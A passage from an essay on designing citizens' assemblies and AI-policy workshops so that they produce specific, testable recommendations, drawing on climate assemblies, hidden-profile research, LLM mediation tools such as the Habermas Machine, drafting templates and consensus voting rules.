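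Time wasn't the only constraint, however, because some tables produced details that the recommendations lack. Participants cited the fifty-year commitments made to transport infrastructure as their benchmark, and including this would have raised the strategy's score to 2. Participants at some tables wanted platforms that break child safety law to face bans or significant fines, but the recommendation is for "cross-jurisdictional consequences". The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that participants called for a statutory public benefit requirement before private companies can use Scottish health data, but the recommendation is to develop "improved mechanisms and guidance". Participants at several tables also wanted children to help design online safety rules, which no recommendation mentions.

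### Climate Assembly UK and its prepared options

Neither AI forum shows what happens when a convener prepares the choices in advance. The best evidence comes from assemblies on climate change, but some of it may not apply to AI, because AI policy has no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions, a single quantity that everyone agrees to measure.

Six select committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK, in which 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the later ones online. Parliament had just set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and the committees asked the assembly how the UK should meet it. They also listed the topics they cared about and the ones to drop if time ran short, which included freight and industrial emissions. For *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021), Elstub, Carrick and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the members and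 observed the sessions.

Even with a numerical target, the subject was too big for the time. The organisers therefore divided the members at random into three groups of about 36, covering travel, the home, and food and consumption. On some decisions only the relevant group voted. One organiser explained that the other members had not heard the evidence and so could not cast an informed vote. Several members disliked the arrangement. On a five-point scale where 1 is the most positive answer, members' average rating of their own influence on decisions worsened from 2.1 on the first weekend to 3.0 on the third, after the split. One member objected that the public would assume he supported proposals on farming and housing when he had not heard the information behind them.

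Expert advisers wrote most of the options before the members voted. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in the travel group. The members ranked three ready-made futures, and their votes split evenly between two of them. The final report combined the two into a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2 to 5 per cent per decade. This became one of the assembly's best-known recommendations, and it would score at least 2 on the specificity scale. But the figures came from the experts, as did some of the reasons. One speaker's slide read "Air quality will also improve quickly", and the report presented almost the same phrase as a view members had expressed.

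On the last weekend, the organisers let members propose their own recommendations. The assembly backed 39 of these, but members had no further evidence sessions or help with drafting. Demski and colleagues found that the recommendations mostly repeated earlier principles, and that the few bolder ideas, such as a law to protect future generations, stayed abstract.

This is the most useful comparison in the section, because the members, the topic and the organisers were the same. The assembly endorsed dates and percentages when experts had prepared options, but produced principles when members wrote from scratch in a hurry. The comparison is imperfect because, by the time members wrote their own text, they were meeting online and earlier votes had already dealt with many of the obvious specific measures.

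### How the French Convention drafted law

The French Citizens' Convention on Climate had its members do the drafting and gave them much more help with it. President Macron announced it in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. The question was how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The original plan, published by the Convention's host, France's economic, social and environmental council (CESE), allowed six months. The 150 members met seven times over nearly nine months, and once more in February 2021.

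The members worked in five groups, on transport, food, consumption, housing, and work and manufacturing. Demski and colleagues follow the 28 members of the consumption group from session to session. The group began with loose themes such as waste and awareness. By the third session, facilitators had condensed its ideas into eight measures. The members ranked these and took the top five to the plenary. In the fourth session they decided to count emissions from imported goods as well, dropped a measure and added others. Legal experts then commented on the wording, and businesses and other interested parties responded in the fifth session. Each session in Paris lasted two and a half days, so a four-day assembly like the Swiss one would have ended during the group's second session, when it had only its first rough proposals.

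After the sixth session, in March 2020, a legal committee began turning the measures into law. Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique* (2020) is the committee's own account of its work. Its ten members included a judge of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, a law lecturer, an official in charge of carbon markets and several policy specialists. The committee was instructed to start with the simplest measures and those that would cut emissions most. When the seventh session was delayed, it had time to attempt all the measures.

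The committee members divided up the measures and wrote a sheet for each measure or group of measures. They reviewed every sheet together, then discussed the sheets with the Convention's facilitators. A typical sheet showed which article of which legal code would change, with deletions struck through and additions in purple. The committee also warned where a measure would conflict with the constitution or EU law, where existing law already did what the citizens wanted, and where a starting date was unrealistic. It gave no opinion on whether a measure was a good idea. The citizens decided whether to put the legal texts in their final report.

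When the citizens had not given a rate or a date, the committee drafted the clause anyway and put the missing part in square brackets. AI workshops could copy this simple device. The sentence "companies will report serious incidents within [ ] days" shows that a decision is missing, whereas "companies should report incidents promptly" looks finished.

The committee did not draft legal text for every measure. Some measures were guidance for officials, or positions for France to take in European negotiations, and did not belong in a statute. Others needed technical standards that nobody could write without consulting the industry. Some duplicated existing law, and the citizens had not specified what to change. The committee classed all of these as "recommendations", and argued that some might achieve more by guiding officials than as a few lines in a legal code.

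The share of the Convention's 149 measures that came out as usable legal text is harder to establish, because the committee's account gives no total. One member told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that 20 of the food group's 42 measures had draft legislation attached, but that was only one of the five groups. *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Duvic-Paoli, 2022) reports the environment ministry's estimate that 40 per cent of all the measures called for legislation, 20 per cent belonged in the budget and 10 per cent needed an executive act such as a decree. Those figures show the type of instrument each measure needed, not whether anyone had drafted it.

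"Usable" also meant different things for different measures. For narrow measures, the committee thought its wording was close to what parliament could adopt. For large ones, such as shorter working hours, it drafted one or two key clauses and listed what else would have to change. It had not been able to consult the affected professions or every ministry, and any bill would still need the compulsory consultations.

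### What the government did with the texts

Macron had promised to pass the Convention's proposals on "without filter", to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. In January 2020 he told the members that "the more precise, clear and detailed" their proposals were, the less filtering there would be. Legal texts would go forward as written if they complied with the constitution, but ideas would need other people to work them out. This gave members a direct incentive to be specific, which few forums have had. Macron also reserved the right to set proposals aside, and rejected three in June 2020.

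The government presented its climate bill in February 2021. *Analyse juridique PJL* (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2021) compares the bill, article by article, with the legal committee's own drafts. Its chapter on consumption covers twelve proposals. The committee judged the legal effect equivalent in five cases, although one of these left out university students. It found substantive differences in the other seven, six of which concerned advertising.

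| Subject | Convention's text | Government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Returnable glass bottles | A deposit scheme that could become general from 2025 | The same wording |
| Selling goods loose, without packaging | In shops over 300 square metres, 25 per cent of sales by 2023, 35 per cent by 2025 and 50 per cent by 2030 | An aim of 20 per cent of floor space by 2030, in shops over 400 square metres |
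| Advertising in letterboxes | A ban from 2021 | A three-year local trial of a ban that householders could opt out of |
| Advertising from aircraft | A national ban with a fine of €30,000 | A fine of €1,500 for ignoring a ban where one already existed |

The government changed other figures in the same way. Duvic-Paoli notes that the Convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the government chose a limit of two and a half hours. Demski and colleagues cite a 2024 count by Averchenkova, which found that the authorities had carried out 20 per cent of all the measures in their original form or a stronger one and 51 per cent in a partial or modified form, and had dropped or not yet acted on 22 per cent.

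Detailed drafting therefore didn't bind the government, even with a president's public promise behind it, but it made the changes easy to see. A minister cannot plausibly claim that 50 per cent is the same as 20 per cent, or €30,000 the same as €1,500.

Ireland's assembly shows how little an outsider can do with a general text. Its 99 residents had five topics to cover, and the organisers planned only one weekend on climate change until the members asked for a second. The question was how the state could make Ireland "a leader in tackling climate change". One of the 13 recommendations was that the state should "take a leadership role in addressing climate change", which more or less restates the question. Duvic-Paoli observes that without targets the government could follow this only in spirit. The text was still useful because a parliamentary committee spent six months working through it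 and produced 42 priority recommendations. A general text can become specific later if someone has the job of finishing it, but most AI workshops have no such committee.

### Too many differences at once

These cases cannot prove that a narrow remit and plenty of time cause specific text. The Swiss residents and the Edinburgh participants differed in expertise, number and who wrote the final wording, as well as in time. The two climate assemblies shared a topic and met for a similar number of weekends, but only the French members had a legal committee and a president's promise. The French organisers did not select for attitudes to climate change, and their members were keener on climate policy than the general public. The assemblies' budgets also differed. Elstub and colleagues report that money determined the length of the British assembly, and Duvic-Paoli regards the French assembly's funding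 as exceptional.

The two climate cases also don't fit the simple theory. The French question, which referred to social justice, was more open, and the French members had more freedom over the agenda. Demski and colleagues suggest that open processes like this may produce less specific recommendations. Yet the Convention produced clauses ready to insert into legal codes, probably because of its lawyers and repeated drafting. This suggests that help with drafting can make up for a broad question if the forum has months to use it.

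A workshop could test the effect of the remit with little extra work. Edinburgh had thirteen tables working in parallel. An organiser could assign participants to tables at random, give half the tables a broad question and half a narrow one on the same subject, and have two people score the cards without knowing which table wrote each one. Both groups would then have the same topic, time, budget and type of participant.

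### Who narrows the question

The main objection to a narrow remit is that whoever writes the question can steer the answer. Climate Assembly UK offers some evidence for this. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed to win a majority there, but Demski and colleagues point out that the members had heard no evidence for an earlier date and that the whole assembly assumed a 2050 target. Elstub and colleagues cite the political theorist Richardson, who argues that forums with a fixed agenda "will tell us little of value about the popular will". A company that held a workshop on how to label AI-generated images would not learn whether people wanted it to generate such images.

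But a convener can still influence the outcome when the remit is broad. The Swiss residents could raise any subject they liked, and they proposed, among other things, lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL first among the examples. Salathé, of EPFL, had addressed them on each of the first two days. At Edinburgh, the university wrote recommendations for long-term funding of the national supercomputer, which it hosts, and for a permanent citizens' assembly with itself as partner. None of this proves that the hosts pushed for these results. The Swiss residents rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and the survey before the assembly found that people trusted universities more than any other organisation to develop AI responsibly. Still, when the question is broad, somebody has to decide which parts of a long discussion matter most, and outsiders can see that choice less easily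 than the wording of a narrow question.

Open agendas can also give power to a few participants. In France, the organisers dropped a planned discussion of a carbon tax after some members objected, and it is unclear whether the rest agreed. The legal committee also had influence, and the campaign group Attac complained that the committee had narrowed some proposals by staying within existing institutions. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who observed the Convention, concluded in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022) that the input from those running it was significant but did not take away the citizens' freedom of choice. It helped that the working document members reviewed in the later sessions marked which words came from citizens, which from experts and which from facilitators.

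Elstub and colleagues propose dividing the decision. The commissioning authority sets a broad policy area in which it actually wants advice, and the members choose the specific question after receiving some initial information. This seems the best answer to the objection, although it takes time, as the Swiss assembly's third day shows. The Swiss residents chose their own subjects, but they kept five and had one day left to write.

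A two-day workshop has no time to choose its own question, but the convener could arrange this by email. A month ahead, the convener would send the participants three candidate questions, and they could add a fourth before voting for one. If they chose incident reporting, the question might be "Which incidents should AI companies report, to which authority, and within how many days?" The convener would then know whom to invite, including an official from an authority that might receive the reports and an engineer who has investigated such incidents. Participants who think companies should have no such duty could argue for that too, if the convener included it among the permitted answers.

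## Discussion, and the merging of notes into themes

Even when a workshop has a narrow question and enough time, somebody has to merge what the participants produce. In many workshops, people at each table write their ideas on sticky notes, one per note, and put them on a wall. A facilitator then groups the notes under headings (theme clustering), and participants each place a few stickers beside the headings they care about most (dot voting). At the end, a rapporteur from each table sums up for the room.

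Written notes let a junior official who would never interrupt a minister give an opinion, and within half an hour everyone can see the range of views in the room. But the final text usually comes from the headings, which keep very little of what people wrote.

### Six notes about transparency

Suppose one table at the invented two-day workshop writes these notes:

| Note | Writer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
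| 1 | Campaigner | Publish all safety test results within 30 days of release |
| 2 | Company engineer | Give test results to the government's testing institute only |
| 3 | Regulator | Report serious incidents to us within 15 days |
| 4 | Start-up founder | No new reporting duties for firms with fewer than 50 staff |
| 5 | Welfare adviser | Every January, each city lists the AI systems it uses to decide on benefits |
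| 6 | Teacher | Chatbots must tell users at the start that they are machines |

Four of the six notes contain a figure or a date. Notes 1 and 2 contradict each other, and note 4 would exempt some companies from notes 1 and 3.

Some content is lost as soon as people write their notes. The engineer told her neighbours that criminals could use published results to find a system's weak points, but there was no room for that on the note. Her reason might have led the table to a compromise, such as publishing the scores and keeping the methods of attack confidential.

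The facilitator then sorts the notes by subject. He puts notes 1 and 2 together because they both mention test results, although a government could not adopt both. He adds the others because they all involve sharing information in some way.

Next he needs a heading that fits every note in the group, so it can include only what they all share. Notes 1 and 2 are both about companies' test results. Adding note 3 reduces the common ground to the idea that companies should tell somebody something about safety. Note 5 concerns cities, so "companies" has to go. Note 4 is a request for less disclosure, so "should tell" has to go too. The facilitator writes "Transparency". Adding a note to a group can only reduce what its members share, so large groups tend to get the vaguest headings.

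In the dot vote, each of the workshop's sixty participants has three stickers. "Transparency" gets 45 stickers and "Independent audits", where every note asks for the same yearly inspection, gets 28. Suppose that 20 of the 45 came from people who want publication, 15 from people who want confidential reporting and 10 from people who care about the cities' lists. Then the audit proposal has more support than any single proposal under "Transparency" but ranks below it. The facilitator could have reversed the order by splitting "Transparency" into two headings.

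The rapporteur has one minute to speak, as the table speakers did at Edinburgh. That allows about 150 words, or 25 for each of six headings, so she reports "strong support for transparency". The drafter, who was at another table, writes this up as "more transparent governance". The phrase is not a compromise, because the campaigner and the engineer never found out that they disagreed.

HTI's *Shaping our Future Symposium*, a write-up by an institute at the University of Technology Sydney, describes a similar outcome at a real event in early 2024, where more than 90 people discussed AI governance in small groups. Some thought organisations should "just jump in and iterate as you go", while others preferred to "wait and see in a changing landscape". A company can't do both with the same product. The write-up continues, "Either way, AI governance practices need to be flexible". It does not give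 the number of people on each side or their reasons, so a reader can't tell which approach would suit a hospital, for example.

No experiment seems to have compared what groups write from the same notes with and without clustering them. The case against clustering therefore rests on reasoning about how headings work and on examples like this one and Edinburgh, where several details from the tables are missing from the recommendations.

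### Facts that nobody mentions

Clustering can only remove what somebody has written down. Much useful knowledge is never written down, because people in groups spend most of their time discussing what they all already know.

Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the best answer becomes clear only if members share facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic version, in which groups of four university students had to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand as good, neutral or bad. Candidate A had the most good attributes.

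In one condition every student read everything. In another, the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only one part of A's good side and all of B's:

| Candidate | Full profile | What each student read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 4 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

Together, the four students had the complete profiles, so they could have worked out that A was best. But groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred at the start. Stasser and Titus also tested what the students remembered before and after talking, and found that discussion tended to preserve their distorted picture of the candidates.

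They give two reasons for this. First, the more people know a fact, the more likely it is that one of them will recall and mention it. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that one person knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. A fact that all four people in a group know comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and with eight people it comes up 94 per cent of the time. Second, people remember facts that support the option they already favour, and feel that they are expected to argue for it.

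In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. These groups also talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 experiments covering 25 years, and *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. Groups that brought out more of their unshared information made better decisions. The correlation was 0.56, which is large by the standards of psychology and corresponds to about 31 per cent of the variation in decision quality. The proportion of the discussion that dealt with unshared information was less closely related to decision quality, with a correlation of 0.25, or about 6 per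 cent of the variation. A group seems to gain more from hearing every member's facts than from discussing a few of them at length.

Nicholson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40 per cent of groups found the best answer when they exchanged facts before anyone stated a preference, compared with 7 per cent when they started with preferences. Another team calculated that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because people judge new information by whether it fits what they already think.

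### From the laboratory to the policy workshop

In these experiments, the researchers designed the task to have one best answer, but an AI policy question may have none, or different ones for people with different values. The experiments measured whether groups chose well, and nobody has tested whether sharing more facts leads a group to write more specific text.

There is still good reason to expect discussion in mixed workshops to favour what participants already have in common. In a workshop on a reporting rule for AI incidents, for example, an engineer may know how long an investigation takes, a lawyer which authority may legally receive the report, and an official how many reports its staff can read. All three know that incidents are bad and that someone should report them, and that is roughly what such workshops publish. They would need to combine their separate knowledge to agree on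 details such as "15 days" and "the regulator".

Other differences suggest the problem is worse outside the laboratory. Workshop tables are often larger than four, which increases the advantage of shared facts. The students also had no reason to withhold information, whereas a company employee may know exactly how many incidents the company had last year but not be free to say.

Policy workshops have one advantage because conveners invite people for what they know. In one of the experiments that Nicholson and colleagues review, groups made better decisions when members could see who knew what. A list of job titles probably doesn't show this well enough. With a description such as "has investigated four AI incidents at a hospital", participants know what to ask that person about.

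In the reviewed research, two other measures made no difference: changing the size of the group and making it answer to an outside audience. A convener who promises to publish the discussion should not expect this alone to bring out hidden facts.

### Statements written by language models

An organiser can now give the participants' notes to a language model instead of a facilitator and get a summary in seconds. The Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to do something more ambitious. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained it to write statements that a divided group could endorse, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

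The participants worked in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statements, and members ranked several of these themselves to choose one. Members then wrote criticisms, the system produced revised statements in the same way, and the group voted again. A round took about 15 minutes.

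Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by training one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offering a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

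Members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. A further test, in which some groups got revisions that ignored their criticisms, showed that the criticisms themselves helped. Groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

These results are good evidence that the machine was better than briefly trained amateurs at writing something people would endorse. But we can't infer much from them about whether it would write testable commitments. The researchers trained it to maximise endorsement, so a deadline would count in a statement's favour only if the participants liked it. The questions were also fairly specific. For example, an agreement to lower the voting age to 16 includes a number because the researchers put it in the question.

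Some of the same researchers have since raised the problem. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that applying the method to large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would help them find where a detail disappeared. But each level would also be another round of merging, so the final statement could be as empty as a facilitator's heading.

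Critics object to the aim of consensus as well as to its vague wording. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal.

#### Do vague statements win more support?

If vague wording wins more agreement, a system that maximises agreement will learn to write vaguely. Ravi and colleagues accept that this can happen. Their scoring guide gives the example "the wage should be fair", a statement that may have high support but low quality.

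Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguous statements attract broader support in four public discussions on Pol.is, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. One discussion was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and the other three were about climate policy in Austria. They treated a statement as ambiguous if people would disagree about what it permits. To measure this, a language model invented concrete cases for each statement, and 30 simulated people, also played by a language model, judged whether the statement allowed each case. Ambiguous statements did not reliably get more support from both of the main opinion groups in any of the four discussions.

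They also scored the Habermas Machine's own statements. As ambiguity increased, fewer participants strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the number who disagreed changed little. Vague wording seems to have weakened support for the statements without winning over opponents.

This is useful but not strong evidence against a common assumption. It is a correlation, and ambiguous statements may differ from clear ones in other ways, such as length. The simulated raters are also imperfect. When Dong and colleagues compared them with real people on 20 university speech policies, the two rankings of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48. Nobody has made the same comparison for the Pol.is or Habermas data. Members of the public voting on a website also have less at stake than companies agreeing to a text that will apply to them.

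#### What happens to minority views

A summary can also lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected thousands of written opinions from Americans and had 18 language models summarise them. It then trained a separate model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

For two of its questions, one study asked 1,000 people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Summaries represented those who said yes less well, with a gap of up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the study used software to identify opinions with unusual content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so the pattern is probably real, though small.

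The two methods picked out mostly different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, though their opinions could be quite ordinary. People with unusual ideas, such as one who thought tariffs help to restart conversations about race, often didn't realise their ideas were unusual. A workshop that asks "does anyone disagree with this summary?" may therefore miss the participant whose note was unlike all the others.

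The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave minorities about their proportional weight in its first drafts and somewhat more in its revised ones. This may be because participants could criticize a draft in writing before the system revised it. If so, the round of criticism is worth copying whether a person or a model writes the summary.

Organisers should be more wary of replacing the discussion itself with AI agents. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), AI agents debated ethical questions and news stories with each other. As the agents converged, they lost much of the evidence they had started with, and their positions varied far less than those in real discussions on social media.

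#### Asking for detail

Whoever builds such a system chooses its aim. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), in *From Divergence to Consensus*, judged three language models by how closely their proposals resembled the participants' opinions in meaning. On that measure, "AI should be transparent" might score quite well against the six notes. Ravi and colleagues instead have a model score each statement partly on how "concrete and testable" it is. An organiser could score a draft the same way while the participants are still in the room.

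Another approach, generative social choice, drops the requirement for a single statement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total number of words and have a language model fill that limit with several statements, which may contradict each other. Roughly, each group of like-minded people gets a share of the words in proportion to its size. If nine people out of ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority's view gets 90 per cent of the words.

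With a limit of 100 words, twelve of the workshop's sixty participants would control 20 words. That is enough for "companies should give safety test results to the government's testing institute only", and the campaigner's demand for publication could appear next to it. Neither side would have to drop details to agree on a shared sentence. In tests on drug reviews and a discussion of city improvements, the method did better than four alternatives on user satisfaction and proportionality, but the researchers did not measure specificity. A list of opposing statements also gives participants a clear choice without committing them to either option.

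### Four ways to keep the detail

**Silent writing before discussion.** In the nominal group technique, people first write down their ideas silently and alone. They then take turns reading out one idea each while someone records them all, ask clarifying questions, and vote privately. Delphi, which expert panels use, applies a similar principle by questionnaire. Consultancies recommend the nominal group technique (for example, The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*), but the better evidence comes from the hidden-profile experiments. According to a psychology blog, *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues found that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

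Facilitators normally ask for ideas straight away, which invites people to state a position. The experiment in which groups did better by holding back their preferences at first suggests that it would be better to start by asking for facts, with a question such as "What do you know about this that others here may not?", and to collect proposals later.

A facilitator can still group notes, as long as the original notes stay visible and people vote on those rather than on the heading. Participants should also check each group for pairs that a government or company could not carry out together. They would then see notes 1 and 2 as two options on test results, with the engineer's reason written underneath. The French climate convention did something similar when it marked which words came from citizens, experts and facilitators. This takes almost no extra work or money, and a photograph of the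 wall is enough for the record. However, there is no direct evidence that it makes the final text more specific.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes drafting guidelines clause by clause with the American public, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The researchers first found answers that people in different demographic groups agreed with. GPT-4 turned these into separate clauses, and the researchers' software found the participant's answer closest to each clause and estimated how well it justified the clause. The researchers used these estimates to choose the clauses for a first draft. Experts then pointed out ambiguities and missing cases, a new sample of the public commented, and a larger sample voted on each clause.

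Each set of guidelines took two weeks and cost about $10,000, and between 75 and 81 per cent of people supported them. Removing ambiguities evidently did not destroy support. Without a comparison group, though, the figures can't show that a vaguer text would have done worse.

A sentence template can give a workshop part of the benefit. Munarini (2025), in *When no one shows up (at first)*, describes sessions on AI in hiring where participants wrote measures in the form "A [person/role] should [action]". Most of the published examples specify who should act, as in "Hiring platforms should clearly explain how gamification assesses learning ability". But one, "Candidates should be given the possibility to do the same interview in different formats", omits who must offer the formats. None of the examples has a date. The template would be more useful if it also had blanks for a deadline and for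 the evidence that would settle the matter, and if the facilitator returned any card with an empty blank.

Before approving a sentence, participants try to describe something a signatory could do that would clearly break it. If they can't, the sentence isn't testable. If they disagree about whether a particular act would break it, the disagreement shows which word needs defining.

The closest evidence is from Nicholson and colleagues, who asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why. In a hiring task, this improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the group's choice, also made better decisions but had more personal conflict. Asking the whole group to argue against a sentence probably causes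 less friction, because no one person has to play the opponent.

Dong and colleagues' measure can be used to score the answers. If x is the share of people who think the sentence allows a given test case, the score for that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. The sentence's score is the average over all the test cases.

Suppose eight people at a table test the statement "companies should report serious incidents promptly" on three cases, and then test a rewritten version, "companies will report to the regulator, within 15 days, any incident that puts a person in hospital."

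| Case | Say the first version allows it | Score | Say the rewritten version allows it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company reports an incident to the regulator after ten days | 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 8 of 8 | 0.00 |
| A chatbot's advice puts one user in hospital and the company tells nobody | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 of 8 | 0.44 |
| A company reports an incident only to its own ethics board | 1 of 8 | 0.44 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 |
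| Average | | 0.73 | | 0.15 |

The remaining disagreement is about the chatbot. One person thinks the user's own decision, not the advice, led to the hospital stay, so the drafters need to say what "puts" means. The scores are useful only for comparing versions with the same people and the same cases, since another table might choose harder cases and get higher scores for both versions.

### A sample one-day agenda

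The author designed the agenda below, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is meant for sixty professionals at eight tables who have already chosen, by email, the question about incident reporting.

| Time | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | The convener explains the question and says in a sentence what each person at a table has direct experience of | People know whom to ask |
| 9.20 | Silent writing: two facts each that others may not know, with no proposals | 120 signed cards |
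| 9.35 | Each table reads out its facts in turn and asks questions, still without proposals | A shared list of facts at each table |
| 10.35 | Break | |
| 10.50 | Silent writing: "[Who] will [do what] by [when], and [evidence] will show it" | One proposal each |
| 11.05 | Tables group the cards by subject, place incompatible cards side by side and leave every card visible | Options, with reasons |
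| 12.00 | Participants put stickers on individual cards | Four leading proposals |
| 12.20 | Lunch, while three drafters write four clauses, put square brackets where a detail is missing and note the cards they used | A first draft |
| 13.30 | Two tables work on each clause and fill in the brackets | Two versions of each clause |
| 14.30 | Tables swap clauses, ask "what would break this?" and score both versions on the same three cases | A list of words to define |
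| 15.15 | Break, while the drafters revise | A second draft |
| 15.35 | Everyone goes through the draft on a screen, 15 minutes for each clause | Final wording |
| 16.35 | Votes on each clause separately, with written reasons from those against | A text and a record of dissent |

The participants' own cards replace speeches and a panel. Residents who are new to the subject would need hearings first, which would add at least a day. The convener should also expect some cards to contain facts that complicate a proposal. If an engineer writes that her company needs 40 days to investigate an incident, the 15-day proposal becomes hard to defend early in the day, and the tables may settle on a short first notice followed by a full report.

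The schedule is tightest in the last hour, because a disputed definition can easily take more than 15 minutes. If time runs out, the group should publish the clause with the brackets still in it and give both proposed figures. If the workshop has only half a day, the convener should cut the clauses to one or two but keep the silent writing and the test cases.

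## The rule for agreement

The sample agenda ends with a vote on each clause, so the organiser must decide beforehand how many votes a clause needs. Under a consensus rule, a single objection blocks a clause. That seems fair, because nobody has to endorse a sentence they oppose, but it makes specific sentences much harder to pass than vague ones.

### Ten people and one clause

Suppose ten participants each have an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting the clause "companies will report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days". The chance that all ten accept it is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. If the clause instead reads "companies should report serious incidents promptly" and each person is 99 per cent likely to accept it, the chance that all ten accept is about 90 per cent. The vague version can win even if nobody prefers it, because it is less likely to draw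 an objection.

If eight votes out of ten are enough, the specific clause passes 68 per cent of the time. That adds together the chances of exactly eight acceptances (30 per cent), nine (27 per cent) and ten (11 per cent). The same sums for a workshop of sixty give a starker result:

| Group and rule | Specific clause passes | Vague clause passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people, all must accept | 11% | 90% |
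| Ten people, eight must accept | 68% | Over 99% |
| Sixty people, all must accept | About 1 time in 650,000 | 55% |
| Sixty people, 48 must accept | 58% | Over 99% |

When everyone must accept a clause, adding people always makes agreement less likely. For the clause to have an even chance of passing, each person must be 93 per cent likely to accept it in a group of ten, and almost 99 per cent likely in a group of sixty. Under an 80 per cent rule, a larger group mainly gives a more reliable test of whether support is above 80 per cent. With sixty people, a clause passes 23 per cent of the time if each person is 75 per cent likely to accept it, and 89 per cent of the time if each is 85 per cent likely to.

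Under a strict consensus rule, very little opposition can stop a clause. In the Swiss survey, only 2 per cent were against making AI systems identify themselves as machines. If organisers picked 40 people at random from a population with those views, the group would include at least one opponent 55 per cent of the time, so the proposal would fail more often than it passed.

### Persuasion and trades

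Real participants do not decide independently, because colleagues tend to vote alike and people persuade one another in discussion. If the ten people are five pairs who always agree, the specific clause needs only five independent acceptances, and its chance of passing under a consensus rule rises from 11 to 33 per cent. Discussion may also make each person more likely to accept. If an engineer explains that a first report takes an hour to write, and this raises everyone's chance from 80 to 95 per cent, all ten agree 60 per cent of the time.

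One participant's objection may also encourage others to object. This makes no difference under a consensus rule, because the first objection has already stopped the clause, but under an 80 per cent rule it could defeat a clause that would otherwise have passed comfortably.

Trading across clauses can do more than persuasion to help a group agree on a specific text. Suppose the companies dislike the 15-day limit but badly want the regulator to keep their reports confidential, while the campaigners dislike confidentiality but badly want the limit. Each clause would meet an objection if considered alone, but both sides may accept the two together. This kind of bargaining encourages specific wording, because a company will not give up something it values in return for "appropriate confidentiality". But participants need time to find out what the others want most, and a two-day workshop with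 eight subjects doesn't have enough.

The 99 per cent figure for the vague clause is also an assumption, and Dong and colleagues' results from online voting cast some doubt on it. Companies may still accept "promptly" more readily than the public does, because nobody could easily show that they had been late.

### Writing to win support

Ravi and colleagues developed the specificity scale for an experiment that shows how people write when they are trying to win approval. Each of the 44 students drafted one policy on the minimum wage and one on hiring. The audience was 90 Americans whom the team had already interviewed. A language model read each interview and predicted, from 0 to 100, how much that person would support the student's draft. Students could revise their drafts and recalculate the predictions as often as they liked, and the students who wrote the best-supported proposals won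 $50.

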